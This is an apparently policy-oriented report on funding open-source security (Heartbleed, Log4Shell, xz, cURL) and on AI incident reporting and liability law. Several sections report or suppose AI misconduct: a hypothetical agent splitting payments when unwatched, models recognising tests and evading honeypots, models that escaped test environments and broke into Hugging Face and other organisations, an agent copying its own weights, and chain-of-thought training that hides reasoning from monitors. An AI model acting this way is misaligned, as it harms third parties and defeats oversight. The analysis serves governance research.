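|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Reviewing and testing code | 4 days in total | 49 days in total |
| Weakest link | Writing code | 4 days by each firm | 4 days by each firm |
| Best effort | Building a shared tool | 4 days by one firm | 49 days by one firm |

Four days of review make the program safe 80 percent of the time, and 49 days make it safe 98 percent of the time. The extra 45 days would cost 45,000 dollars and be worth 450,000 dollars to the firms together. They go undone because, once the firms have done four days in total, no single firm gains enough from a fifth to pay for it. With more firms, more review would be worthwhile, but the firms would still do only four days in total.

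Free riding disappears in the weakest-link row, because a firm that slacks lowers its own chance of safe operation. Four days is the best of several stable outcomes, but doing nothing is also stable if every firm expects the others to do nothing. If the firms differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of effort for all. Anderson and Moore conclude that a software company should hire more testers and fewer but more competent programmers. An open-source project can rarely hire anyone, and it takes code from whoever offers it.

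### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free code library that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL that let strangers steal passwords and secret keys from servers, became public on 7 April 2014. It exposed an estimated 24 to 55 percent of popular encrypted websites, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020).

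The foundation that raised money for OpenSSL received about 2,000 dollars a year in donations. ACM Queue estimated that this would buy about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time, for more than half a million lines of code. The foundation also earned money from consulting, though its revenue never passed a million dollars a year. Its fundraiser, Steve Marquess, wrote in an essay reprinted by Zeus News that consulting did not solve the problem because clients paid 250 dollars an hour for features they wanted, and hardly any contract covered code review or security. The foundation also held about 100,000 dollars in signed contracts that nobody had time to carry out. One developer, Stephen Henson, had no other job and lived on the consulting, which is probably why Marquess counts one full-time developer where Walden counts none.

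The faulty code had been public for two years. Marquess pointed out that multinational companies and government agencies used it, that academics had studied OpenSSL closely, and that finding the bug would have made a researcher well known. Each user could reasonably assume somebody else was reading the code.

In the week after news of the Heartbleed bug broke, about two hundred people sent OpenSSL some $9,000, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10. Larger sums came through the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which the Linux Foundation, an industry consortium, set up that month. The initiative asked each company for $100,000 a year for three years, according to eWeek, and by the end of May it had raised $5.4 million. Asking every company for the same amount and publishing the names of those that agreed probably made free riding harder. The Linux Foundation (2014) announced that the money would pay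 for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit.

Walden's study is one of the few to measure what changed after Heartbleed. OpenSSL had two main developers before Heartbleed, and by December 2014 it had fifteen members, four of them paid to work full time. Changes to the code rose from about 46 a month to about 169. The team began requiring a second person to approve every change, and it deleted old code. From 2014 to 2016, people found 91 vulnerabilities, or about 30 a year, up from four a year before. All but five were in code written before Heartbleed. Over the next three years, reports fell to about seven a year and the flaws were less severe. Walden concludes that a low count of known vulnerabilities may only mean that nobody is looking.

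OpenSSL received money and attention at the same time, and Walden compared it only with its own past, so the study cannot show what would have happened without the initiative's money. Sixteen reports name the technique that found the flaw, and in every case it was *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program malformed input until it fails. Nine of those credit a Google service that tests open-source projects, and only one report in the list credits the team that carried out the paid audit. The paid developers may have mattered more, since somebody had to fix the 91 flaws.

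### Log4Shell

The initiative's founders meant to identify important, underfunded projects before the next crisis. They did not prevent the one that came seven years later.

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record what they do. In 2013 its volunteers accepted an outside contributor's feature that turned out to let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw, now known as Log4Shell, on 24 November 2021, and somebody made it public before a fix was available. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government had set up to study such incidents, found in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that the project had clear procedures for vetting new code. The panel thought volunteer projects lacked the resources to have experts audit that code.

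One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its networks, roughly a year's work for sixteen people. The panel found fewer attacks than many experts had predicted, although few organisations collected data on attacks.

Log4j's maintainers had three sponsors before the Log4Shell flaw became known. iTnews' *Log4j's project sponsorship skyrockets after critical bug exploitation* counted 58 soon afterwards, mostly individuals. Substantial money came two years later from Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which was created partly because of Log4Shell. According to the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Log4j*, the fund invested 596,160 euros over 2023 and 2024, and the core maintainers had received no significant financial support before then. That is about 18 euros for each of the 33,000 hours that one American department spent cleaning up after the flaw.

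In *Become a sponsor to Matt Sicker*, Sicker, one of the maintainers, argues that deeper, paid audits might have found the flaw much sooner. He was asking for money at the time, and the OpenSSL audit only modestly supports his claim. The German agency lists the work it commissioned, including fuzzing, faster releases and better documentation. This work should help maintainers catch and fix flaws earlier, but the list does not show how many flaws it caught.

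### The xz backdoor

A maintainer's exhaustion can create a security weakness. According to iTnews, a developer who no longer enjoyed maintaining a free JavaScript package handed it to a stranger in 2018, and the stranger added code that stole from users' Bitcoin wallets.

Somebody did the same thing more patiently to xz, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. From 2021 an account under the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements, while other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that he was slow and urged him to share control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan the authority to publish new versions. In early 2024 two of those versions contained a *backdoor*, a deliberately hidden way in that would have let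 its owner take control of some Linux systems through the program that handles remote logins.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of a database when he noticed that logins on his test machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the backdoor had reached the versions of Linux that most servers run.

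Money might have prevented the xz backdoor by paying for a trusted second maintainer. It could also have made things worse, because a fund looking for xz's most active contributor in 2023 might well have paid Jia Tan, who planted the backdoor. Freund's discovery was a case of best effort, in which one attentive person protected everybody, but he was not looking for a backdoor. If it had run faster, he would have had no reason to investigate.

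### More reports than anyone can handle

AI models have since made flaws easy to find, and the shortage is now of people to deal with them. The program cURL, which transfers data over the internet, has an estimated thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg worked on it in his spare time for 23 years before it became his job. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) notes without complaint that Apple has shipped cURL with its computers for 25 years and never sponsored it.

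Early in 2026 Stenberg, still objecting to worthless AI-written reports, closed cURL's bounty programme. By his account the false reports nearly stopped that spring. Accurate ones then arrived in such numbers that the main maintainers felt close to breaking point. They refused all vulnerability reports throughout July but kept supporting paying customers. This gave companies that depended on cURL a reason to buy a support contract, but no new customers signed up. Stenberg inferred that commercial users were not worried.

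In the autumn a cURL maintainer enrolled the program in Anthropic's free scanning service, and on 5 November the team received 45 vulnerability reports at once. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the final count, which replaces the early one based on 34 reports.

| Verdict on the 45 reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong | 1 |

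The change recommended in the wrong report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg still rates the reports highly because 41 of them identified real problems, though mostly ones that no user had run into. The project had also recently tightened its criteria for calling something a vulnerability, which lowers the number of vulnerabilities counted. Eleven of the bugs still needed fixing when he wrote.

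Some of the companies producing these reports now help pay for the response. In March 2026, according to the Atlantic Council, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to help maintainers sort and fix the flaws AI models find. A Google developer quoted by iTnews put a senior open-source developer's salary at around $350,000. At that rate, the grants would pay about 36 developers for a year. Anthropic's Project Glasswing alone had found 37,966 candidate flaws by November.

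### Why the money came late

Before a crisis, a firm cannot tell whether an audit of a free library would save it 1,000 dollars or nothing. It may not even know that it uses the library, and Log4j had no customer list that anyone could have used to ask for money. A crisis lets every user estimate its own loss on the same day. It also shows which project needs money and draws attention to companies that profit from the project and give nothing. Legal pressure on the developers would not have helped much, because EU law exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and volunteers have little money to pay damages.

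cURL's month without vulnerability reports supports this explanation. The program was as important in July as in any other month, and its maintainers had announced that nobody would handle reports from the public. Neither a disaster nor funding followed.

The crisis did not have to cause much damage to prompt funding. Companies funded OpenSSL within weeks of the disclosure, long before anyone could have added up the losses. They were responding to a flaw that experts had demonstrated and that users could check for on their own servers.

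### Which alignment work is a public good

If a developer publishes a training method that makes models less deceptive, its rivals can use the method without paying for the research. The same is true of *interpretability* tools, which help researchers read a model's internal activity, and of shared tests such as the models with planted habits in AuditBench. Other alignment work benefits mainly the developer that does it. For example, only the office agent's maker can grant the access needed to search it for hidden flaws, and the results apply to that agent.

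Unlike the thousand firms' audit, shared tests become less useful over time. Once trial offices are public, they can end up in the next model's training text, and the model may recognise them. A group of developers could instead keep its tests private and admit only members who pay. That would limit free riding, but outsiders could no longer check whether the tests were any good.

Varian's cases apply separately to alignment research and to its use. Research is close to the best-effort case, because one good method can serve every developer. Use is closer to the weakest-link case if a flaw in any one company's model could harm people everywhere. The developer with the least to gain from care then sets the level of safety, and free research helps mainly by making care cheaper. In the earlier example, if a free tool cut the cost of a day's worth of work from 1,000 to 250 dollars, each firm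 would do nine days' worth instead of four, and the chance of safe operation would rise from 80 to 90 percent.

AI has one advantage over open-source software because only a few companies train the most capable models. Suppose a method costs 20 million dollars to develop and five developers would each gain 30 million from it. Any one of them would pay for it alone, even knowing that the other four would copy it. But if the method only removes flaws that customers never notice, each developer might gain 3 million. The five would then gain 15 million in total, less than the cost, so they would not fund it even together. The rest of the benefit would go to people outside the companies, so governments or charities would have to pay.

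Britain's AI Security Institute launched a fund for alignment research in July 2025 with about 15 million pounds. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for AI safety research, with about 40 million dollars to spend. In 2023 OpenAI and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt offered 10 million dollars in grants to outside researchers. These announcements come from different years, so they do not add up to an annual budget. They also leave out what developers spend on their own staff and computing, which is probably much more and which companies do not usually report separately.

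### Why a developer might pay anyway

The best reason for a developer to pay for alignment research is that it needs the results. A company whose models ignore instructions will lose customers, so it will study the problem even if rivals also benefit. It has less reason to work on misalignment that customers can't see, such as the office agent's night-time payments, which cost the developer nothing.

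Publishing also helps with recruitment, since many researchers want outsiders to read their work. But a new method makes a better paper than another year of maintaining an old test. OpenSSL's clients likewise paid for features while bug reports piled up. A reputation for safety may win over customers and regulators, but pursuing one similarly favors announcements over maintenance. Anthropic's search for software flaws brought it publicity within days, while volunteers were still writing the patches months later.

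A developer also has a reason to withhold its most useful results. Publishing a method that makes a model both more obedient and more pleasant to use gives away a commercial advantage. Methods that only remove hidden flaws offer no such advantage, so a company loses little by publishing them but also has little reason to develop them.

A crisis could bring in money, as Heartbleed did for OpenSSL, but only if it involved something that many developers share. If the office agent's flaw came to light, other companies would expect its maker to pay for the repair. The nearest equivalent of Heartbleed would be a widely used alignment test that the newest models had all learned to recognise. Every developer relying on the test would be exposed at once, and their excellent results would hide the problem.

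## Breach notification and AI incident reporting

A crisis can bring in money only if people hear about it, and a company that has suffered one may prefer to keep quiet. In 2003 a California law began requiring businesses and state agencies to tell people when somebody had obtained their personal information. By 2018 all fifty US states had a *breach notification law* of this kind. The first attempt to measure what such laws achieve came from Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*

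### From a theft to a larger security budget

A draft of the paper by Romanosky and colleagues quotes Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the California bill, on its two aims. The first is to let people know when a thief has their data so that they can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit records, which stops anyone from opening an account in their name. The second is to give companies a reason to prevent further thefts by making them announce the ones that happen. For this incentive to work, six things must happen in order.

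1. Somebody steals the data.
2. The company detects the theft, or an outsider tells it.
3. The theft meets the legal test. In at least 25 states it was enough that an outsider had probably obtained the data, while other states also required a likelihood of harm.
4. The company notifies the people affected.
5. Customers or investors react, or the notices themselves cost enough to matter.
6. The company spends more on security, and so do other companies that fear the same treatment.

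Suppose a company detects half the data thefts it suffers, half of those meet the legal test for notification, and each announcement costs it 4 million dollars in lost sales. The law then adds an average of 1 million dollars to the cost of a theft. It adds little more than the cost of the notification letters if customers keep buying as before, and nothing if the company never detects a theft.

### Who must report, and when

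In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, required listed companies to tell investors about serious cyber incidents. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* gives the deadline as four days after the company decides that the incident is material to investors. A company that is slow to decide therefore has longer to report.

Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), incident reports would go to the US cybersecurity agency CISA so that it can warn other likely targets. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). CISA missed a legal deadline of October 2025 to finish the rule and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still under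 review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on the companies that make the products. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and its main security requirements will apply from 11 December 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software* (2026).

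| Rule | Who reports | What must happen first | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2003 | Holders of personal data | An outsider obtains the data | No fixed number of days in the original law | The people whose data it was |
| SEC, 2023 | Listed companies | The company decides an incident is material | Four business days | Investors |
| CIRCIA, pending | Critical infrastructure | A substantial incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom | CISA |
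| Cyber Resilience Act, 2026 | Makers of digital products | Attackers exploit a vulnerability in the product, or a severe incident affects its security | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | National response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency |

Of these rules, only the European Cyber Resilience Act would apply to the router company. The others would not, because the hijacker took no personal data and the bookshop's losses were not the router company's incident. Under the Act, the company would have to send a warning within a day of learning that somebody was exploiting the missing password check. If an engineer had found the flaw before anyone exploited it, the company would not have had to send one.

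CIRCIA's proposed trigger is just as demanding. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) quotes it as an event that "actually jeopardizes" an information system or the information on it. The office agent's customer could not judge whether the split payments met that test without first knowing that something was wrong with the agent.

### Whether customers and investors react

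Home Depot, an American chain of home improvement stores, apparently learned of its 2014 breach from the journalist Brian Krebs. Criminals had spent months copying 56 million card numbers from its tills. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for signs that customers had left, using debit card payments at 302 stores over 20 weeks, beginning nine weeks before the news broke.

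Home Depot's data breach became public for all its stores on the same day, so Hydari and colleagues had no unaffected stores for comparison. They instead compared the 188 stores that had a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, within three miles with the 114 that did not, reasoning that angry customers could easily leave only if another shop was close. After the news, sales and customer visits changed similarly in both groups. The researchers conclude that breach notification laws may not work, because fear of losing customers is supposed to make companies improve their security.

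Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The reported standard errors are consistent with a fall of up to about 16 percent in sales, but only about 5 percent in visits. The comparison would also miss customers who stopped going to Home Depot whether or not a Lowe's was nearby. Another study they cite, by Janakiraman and colleagues, did find that customers spent less in a retailer's sales channel after criminals breached it, but they moved to the retailer's other channel, and the effect faded.

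Investors react to breach disclosures, but only briefly. A study by Acquisti and colleagues, summarised in the draft by Romanosky and colleagues, found that share prices fell 0.6 percent on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach. For a company worth 10 billion dollars, that is 60 million dollars, but managers have little reason to change a budget over a loss that soon disappears. Ko and Dorantes found that in the year after a breach, affected companies' sales grew more than those of companies without a breach, although their overall performance was worse.

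Investors sometimes blame vendors for faulty software. Telang and Wattal found that vendors' share prices fell when somebody announced a vulnerability in their products, even without a theft. This was presumably because investors could believe that the flaw was real. Investors would find it harder to believe or price an announcement that an office AI agent might behave differently at night.

### Whether crime fell

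Researchers cannot judge notification laws just by counting breaches. The laws led companies to report breaches, so the recorded number rose even if thefts did not. Romanosky and colleagues counted victims instead, using identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

States adopted breach notification laws at different times. California's was the only one until 2005, and five states still had none at the end of 2009. Romanosky and colleagues divided 2002 to 2009 into six-month periods and compared the change in identity theft complaints in states that had just adopted a law with the change elsewhere. They controlled for income, unemployment, population and related laws, such as those that let people freeze their credit records. In the published paper, they estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on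 average.

The estimated reduction was only 2 percent with data up to 2007, according to Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, but grew to 5.7 percent in the later draft. More states had adopted laws by then, so the later estimate rests on better evidence, but a change this large is a reason for some caution.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) uses identity theft reports since 2000 to study the laws over their entire twenty-year history, and analyzes the parts of the laws separately. It estimates what would have happened in each state without the law by using a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the law.

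| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must notify state regulators | About 10% fewer |
| Notification rules apply to encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
| Companies must notify the people affected | About 3–5% fewer |
| Victims may sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Companies must disclose even breaches they judge to be low-risk | About 5% more |

Kesari does not think the effects come mainly from shaming companies. Provisions that help people protect themselves seem to work best, while those meant to punish companies through their reputations may backfire. An increase in reports after low-risk notices might also mean they made people more alert to fraud.

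In contrast, Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, compared states before and after adoption and found no decrease in the number of breaches, their size, or later misuse of the data. They describe these results as precise estimates of zero. Extra reporting under the laws could hide a real fall in the number of breaches, but it would less easily explain why misuse stayed the same. Greenwood and Vaaler suggest that inconsistent standards and poor publicity made the laws ineffective.

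Even the favourable studies therefore find that basic notification reduced crime by only single-digit percentages, and they don't measure spending on security. The reduction could have come entirely from people who froze their credit records after receiving a letter. Notification would still be useful for AI once somebody had discovered a flaw. For example, a firm that learned that its office agent splits payments could take away the agent's access to the bank account.

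### What AI developers must report

Three sets of rules require developers of the most capable models to report incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) describes the two texts as substantially identical. In Europe, developers can sign a code of practice that sets out how to comply with the EU's AI Act.

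SB 53 defines a *critical safety incident* as one of four things:

- death or injury after somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means roughly more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in one incident;
- death or injury after a loss of control of the model;
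- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In California, a developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If death or serious injury is imminent, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. New York requires a report within 72 hours to an office in its Department of Financial Services. Under the EU code, developers report *serious incidents* to the European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. The deadline is 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

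Three hypothetical cases show how much these definitions leave out. In the first, an agent in a hospital overrides its limits and changes a dose, and the patient dies. In the second, a monitoring system inside an AI company stops an agent just as it begins to copy its own weights to an outside server. In the third, before any customer has lost money, a tester finds that the office agent splits invoices when it believes nobody is watching.

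| Case | SB 53 and RAISE | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful incident in a hospital | Report, if the death counts as a loss of control | Report within 10 days |
| Near miss inside the company | Report only if the agent deceived its developer and the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably no incident report, since no serious harm followed |
| Flaw found in testing | No incident report | No incident report |

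The deception clause in SB 53 comes closest to covering hidden misalignment, because it can apply before anybody is hurt. But it excludes deception that a developer provokes in a test designed for that purpose, which is where a developer is most likely to find a hidden flaw. The clause also requires a link to catastrophe, so a developer that caught the office agent deceiving its customer over 900 dollars in real use would have nothing to report. A narrow clause does spare officials many minor reports, and Kesari's result on low-risk breaches suggests that reporting everything has drawbacks.

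### How two break-ins came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. Soon after, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that a contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. The models stole data from one organisation and planted malware at another.

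The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | From April onwards |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face's security team, and OpenAI by its own account | Nobody at the time |
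| Who told the public of a break-in | Hugging Face, on 16 July | Anthropic, on 30 July |
| How the developer identified its models | OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement |
| Delay before the public heard | Three days after the attack ended | At least three months for the earliest case |

Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows of these events only because the companies chose to disclose them. That claim is too strong for Hugging Face, which had announced the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents. A victim with a security team can report a break-in without knowing who did it, as the bookshop could report the flood of traffic. The claim fits Anthropic's cases better, where the models did real damage and neither the victims nor the developer noticed until somebody had a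 reason to look.

California's SB 53 would have required a report only if its deception clause applied, because no one died and the law's threshold for damage is a billion dollars. The EU code is a better fit because it mentions cyberattacks, though it is less clear how far it applies to models still in testing. Its five-day reporting period also starts only when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which for Anthropic would have been months after the first break-in.

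Anthropic's search shows how one developer's disclosure can help another find its own incidents. The break-ins were ordinary computer crimes that left records, and Anthropic knew what to look for once OpenAI had described its own case. A search for hidden misalignment has no such description to start from. The office agent's payment records contain two settled invoices of 450 dollars, which would look normal to a reviewer who didn't already suspect that a payment had been split.

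Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor of AI governance, support a bill in Congress called the FRONTIER Act. It would license independent organisations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Outside reviewers with access to Anthropic's logs might have found the break-ins earlier, but like Anthropic, they would have had to search the logs.

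### Reports that need no incident

SB 53 and RAISE require developers to report on catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Internal use matters because companies often use their most capable models before anyone else can. Anthropic, for example, used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April.

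The laws leave much of the content to the developer. Delaney and colleagues propose a standard under which a developer would report on any internal system that poses a higher risk than its released models, for example because the system is more capable or has fewer safeguards. The developer would make a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that using the system is acceptably safe. If something undermined the argument, the developer would send an update within 14 days. Otherwise it would report quarterly, to catch small changes that add up.

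The safety case has to cover what the model could do (means), whether it is inclined to do harm (motive), and whether it would get the chance (opportunity). Suppose an AI company lets an agent rewrite its training code. Evidence on means would include the agent's scores on programming tests, and evidence on opportunity would include a list of the files it can change without review. To study motive, researchers might set up a *honeypot*, where the agent seems to have an unwatched chance to act against the company.

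Hidden misalignment is a flaw in a model's motives, and a model that recognises tests would pass the honeypot. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motives to become the most important as models gain abilities and access, but these arguments are the hardest to support. The researchers therefore also want developers to report how well a model can tell a test from real use. If a developer reported that the office agent can nearly always tell the difference, a regulator would know not to rely on its thousands of clean trials.

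Evidence about a model's opportunities to cause harm does not depend on the model's honesty. A report could state that the office agent can pay invoices when nobody is logged in, and that no one reviews the payments afterwards. A regulator or customer could act on that without knowing that the agent had a flaw. The developer could limit night-time payments, so the flaw would do less harm even if it stayed hidden.

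Developers can also report their own mistakes in training. Delaney and colleagues cite at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their *chains of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Penalising that reasoning can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out, which makes monitoring less reliable. Anthropic said it was uncertain how far one of the incidents had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. The company could find such a mistake in its records without catching the model doing anything wrong, so a duty to report such errors would apply even when nobody had detected misalignment.

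The guide also sets a deliberately low threshold for mentioning odd behaviour in internal use, such as an attempt to take an unauthorised action. It would have developers explain why serious misalignment found in a rival's model is unlikely in their own. Anthropic's search in July was a voluntary version of this. But developers still write the reports themselves, and Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 and RAISE set no minimum standard for the safety plans developers must follow.

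### Whether a duty to report discourages looking

A developer that must report its test findings may run fewer tests. Suppose a test costs 100,000 dollars and has a one in ten chance of finding a flaw, and finding it early would save 2 million dollars in later repairs and lost customers. The expected saving is 200,000 dollars, so the test is worth running. Now suppose the developer must report each finding to a regulator, which costs it 1.5 million dollars in delay and bad publicity. The expected saving falls to 50,000 dollars, less than the price of the test, so the developer skips it.

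A duty to report does less to discourage developers from looking for flaws that customers would never notice, because they have little commercial reason to look for those anyway. It could still discourage developers who look out of curiosity or conscience, and much of the search for hidden misalignment may depend on them.

Breach notification laws have the same weakness in principle, since a company that does not look for intruders has no breaches to report. Regulators can partly address this for software by treating a company's ignorance as a failure. Hans de Vries, a senior official at the EU's cybersecurity agency, argued in May 2026 that AI scanning tools leave companies no excuse for not knowing about vulnerabilities in their products. That argument would be unfair for hidden alignment flaws while the best tool in AuditBench misses four in ten planted ones.

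A better design would require the developer to report which tests it ran, including those that found nothing, so that a regulator could see which tests it skipped. Reports could also go to the regulator in confidence, which would reduce the harm to the developer from bad publicity. Kesari's finding that notice to regulators did more to reduce identity theft than notice to the public gives this some support, though identity theft is a distant comparison.

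Employees can reveal what a developer leaves out. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks if they tell the authorities about a substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee can't report a flaw that nobody has found, but may know that managers cut the trials short, or that the team stopped using a test because the model had learned to recognise it. Evidence of how hard the developer looked may be the most useful thing an insider can provide about a hidden flaw. The protection is narrow, though, because an employee who warned only that the office agent breaks its payment limit would have trouble showing a danger of catastrophe.

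## Liability for defective software and for AI

A company may have to report a harm without having to pay for it, because liability law decides who pays. If the router company had owed the bookshop its lost sales, a 20,000-dollar review would have been cheap. But for decades, software vendors seldom paid for the damage that vulnerabilities caused.

### Why vendors rarely paid

The licence that customers accept when they install a program typically disclaims responsibility for defects and caps any compensation, often at the price of the product. A household that lost money because of a defect in its 60-dollar router might recover only the 60 dollars.

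The bookshop never accepted the licence, but the American *economic loss rule* probably still bars its claim. Under this rule, people generally have to pay for injuries or property damage they carelessly cause, but not for a stranger's purely financial losses. If a faulty router had set fire to the bookshop's stockroom, the shop could have sued for the burnt books, but it lost only a week of sales. The rule stops a small mistake from producing endless claims. Without it, a driver who blocked a bridge would owe money to everyone who arrived late for work. It also excludes claims for much of the harm that insecure software does.

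Proving the cause is difficult too. The router company could point out that a criminal launched the attack and that the hosting firm could have filtered the traffic. Investigators often cannot identify a single cause of a breach, as Woods noted about warranties. Each of the forty thousand households also lost only an evening of fast internet, which is worth less than an hour of a lawyer's time.

According to the Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024), the decades-old debate over making software vendors legally accountable revived after the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy addressed it.

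### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

Under *negligence*, a vendor pays only if it was careless. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) lists what such a claim generally needs: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. One traditional test of carelessness compares the cost of a precaution with the losses it would be expected to prevent. By that test, the router company was careless to skip its review. If it had done the review and still missed the flaw, it would owe nothing.

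Under *strict liability*, the vendor pays for harm caused by a defect, however careful it was. It would still do the review, and it would also have a reason to take useful precautions no court had thought of. Under negligence, a court has to work out how much care was reasonable, while strict liability leaves that calculation to the vendor, who usually knows more about the product.

A *safe harbour* protects vendors from liability if they follow a set list of practices. Knowing in advance what the law expects may matter more to them than the size of the damages. But a vendor inside the safe harbour gains nothing by adopting a practice that isn't on the list, even one that would cost 10,000 dollars and prevent 100,000 dollars of losses to other people.

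Making vendors liable for all damage can also distort their spending. *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) models a vendor that can invest in preventing attacks or in finding bugs before attackers do. If the vendor announces a bug, expert customers can protect themselves. Suppose prevention costs 300,000 dollars, while finding and announcing the bug costs the vendor 100,000 and its customers 250,000 in precautions. Prevention is cheaper overall, but a vendor that pays only for damage, and not for its customers' precautions, will choose the announcement. In this model, a vendor with full liability therefore spends too little on prevention and too much on later repairs. A minimum security standard, combined with liability for only part of the customers' losses, restores the best outcome.

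Lam assumes that customers and courts can observe what the vendor invests, but customers cannot do so in the lemons market in effort described earlier. Lam also cites a model by Varian in which the party best able to manage the risk should bear all the liability. For the missing password check, that party is clearly the router company, but a household that ignores a patch for two years could have prevented its loss more easily than anyone else.

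Vendors can respond to liability by raising prices or withdrawing products instead of improving them. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that companies should be liable for what their AI systems do, and accepts that this could make many current uses of AI agents commercially unworkable. Liability is hardest on small producers. If the paperwork needed to defend a lawsuit costs 200,000 dollars a year, that is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with a billion dollars in sales and 20 percent for a company with a million.

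### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive from 1985 and applies strict liability to software. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May moved forward by one day. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Directive also covers cloud services, and member states have until 9 December to put it into national law. Member states may not make the rules stricter or looser unless the Directive allows it, so differences between countries should come mostly from how judges apply them. One of the Directive's recitals, quoted in DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

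A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider security requirements and any ability of the product to keep learning after its release. Several of the other provisions deal directly with the obstacles that protected software vendors:

- A contract cannot limit what the manufacturer owes an injured person, so licence terms no longer help.
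- A manufacturer that still controls its software is liable for a defect caused by a missing safety update.
- The manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.
- Claimants who make their case plausible can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
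- A court must also presume a defect, or a causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption.

Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation generally ends after ten years, or 25 for personal injuries that are slow to appear.

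The Directive also exempts non-commercial open-source software. It allows a manufacturer that builds a small software firm's code into a product to agree not to reclaim damages from that firm, although an injured person may still sue the firm directly.

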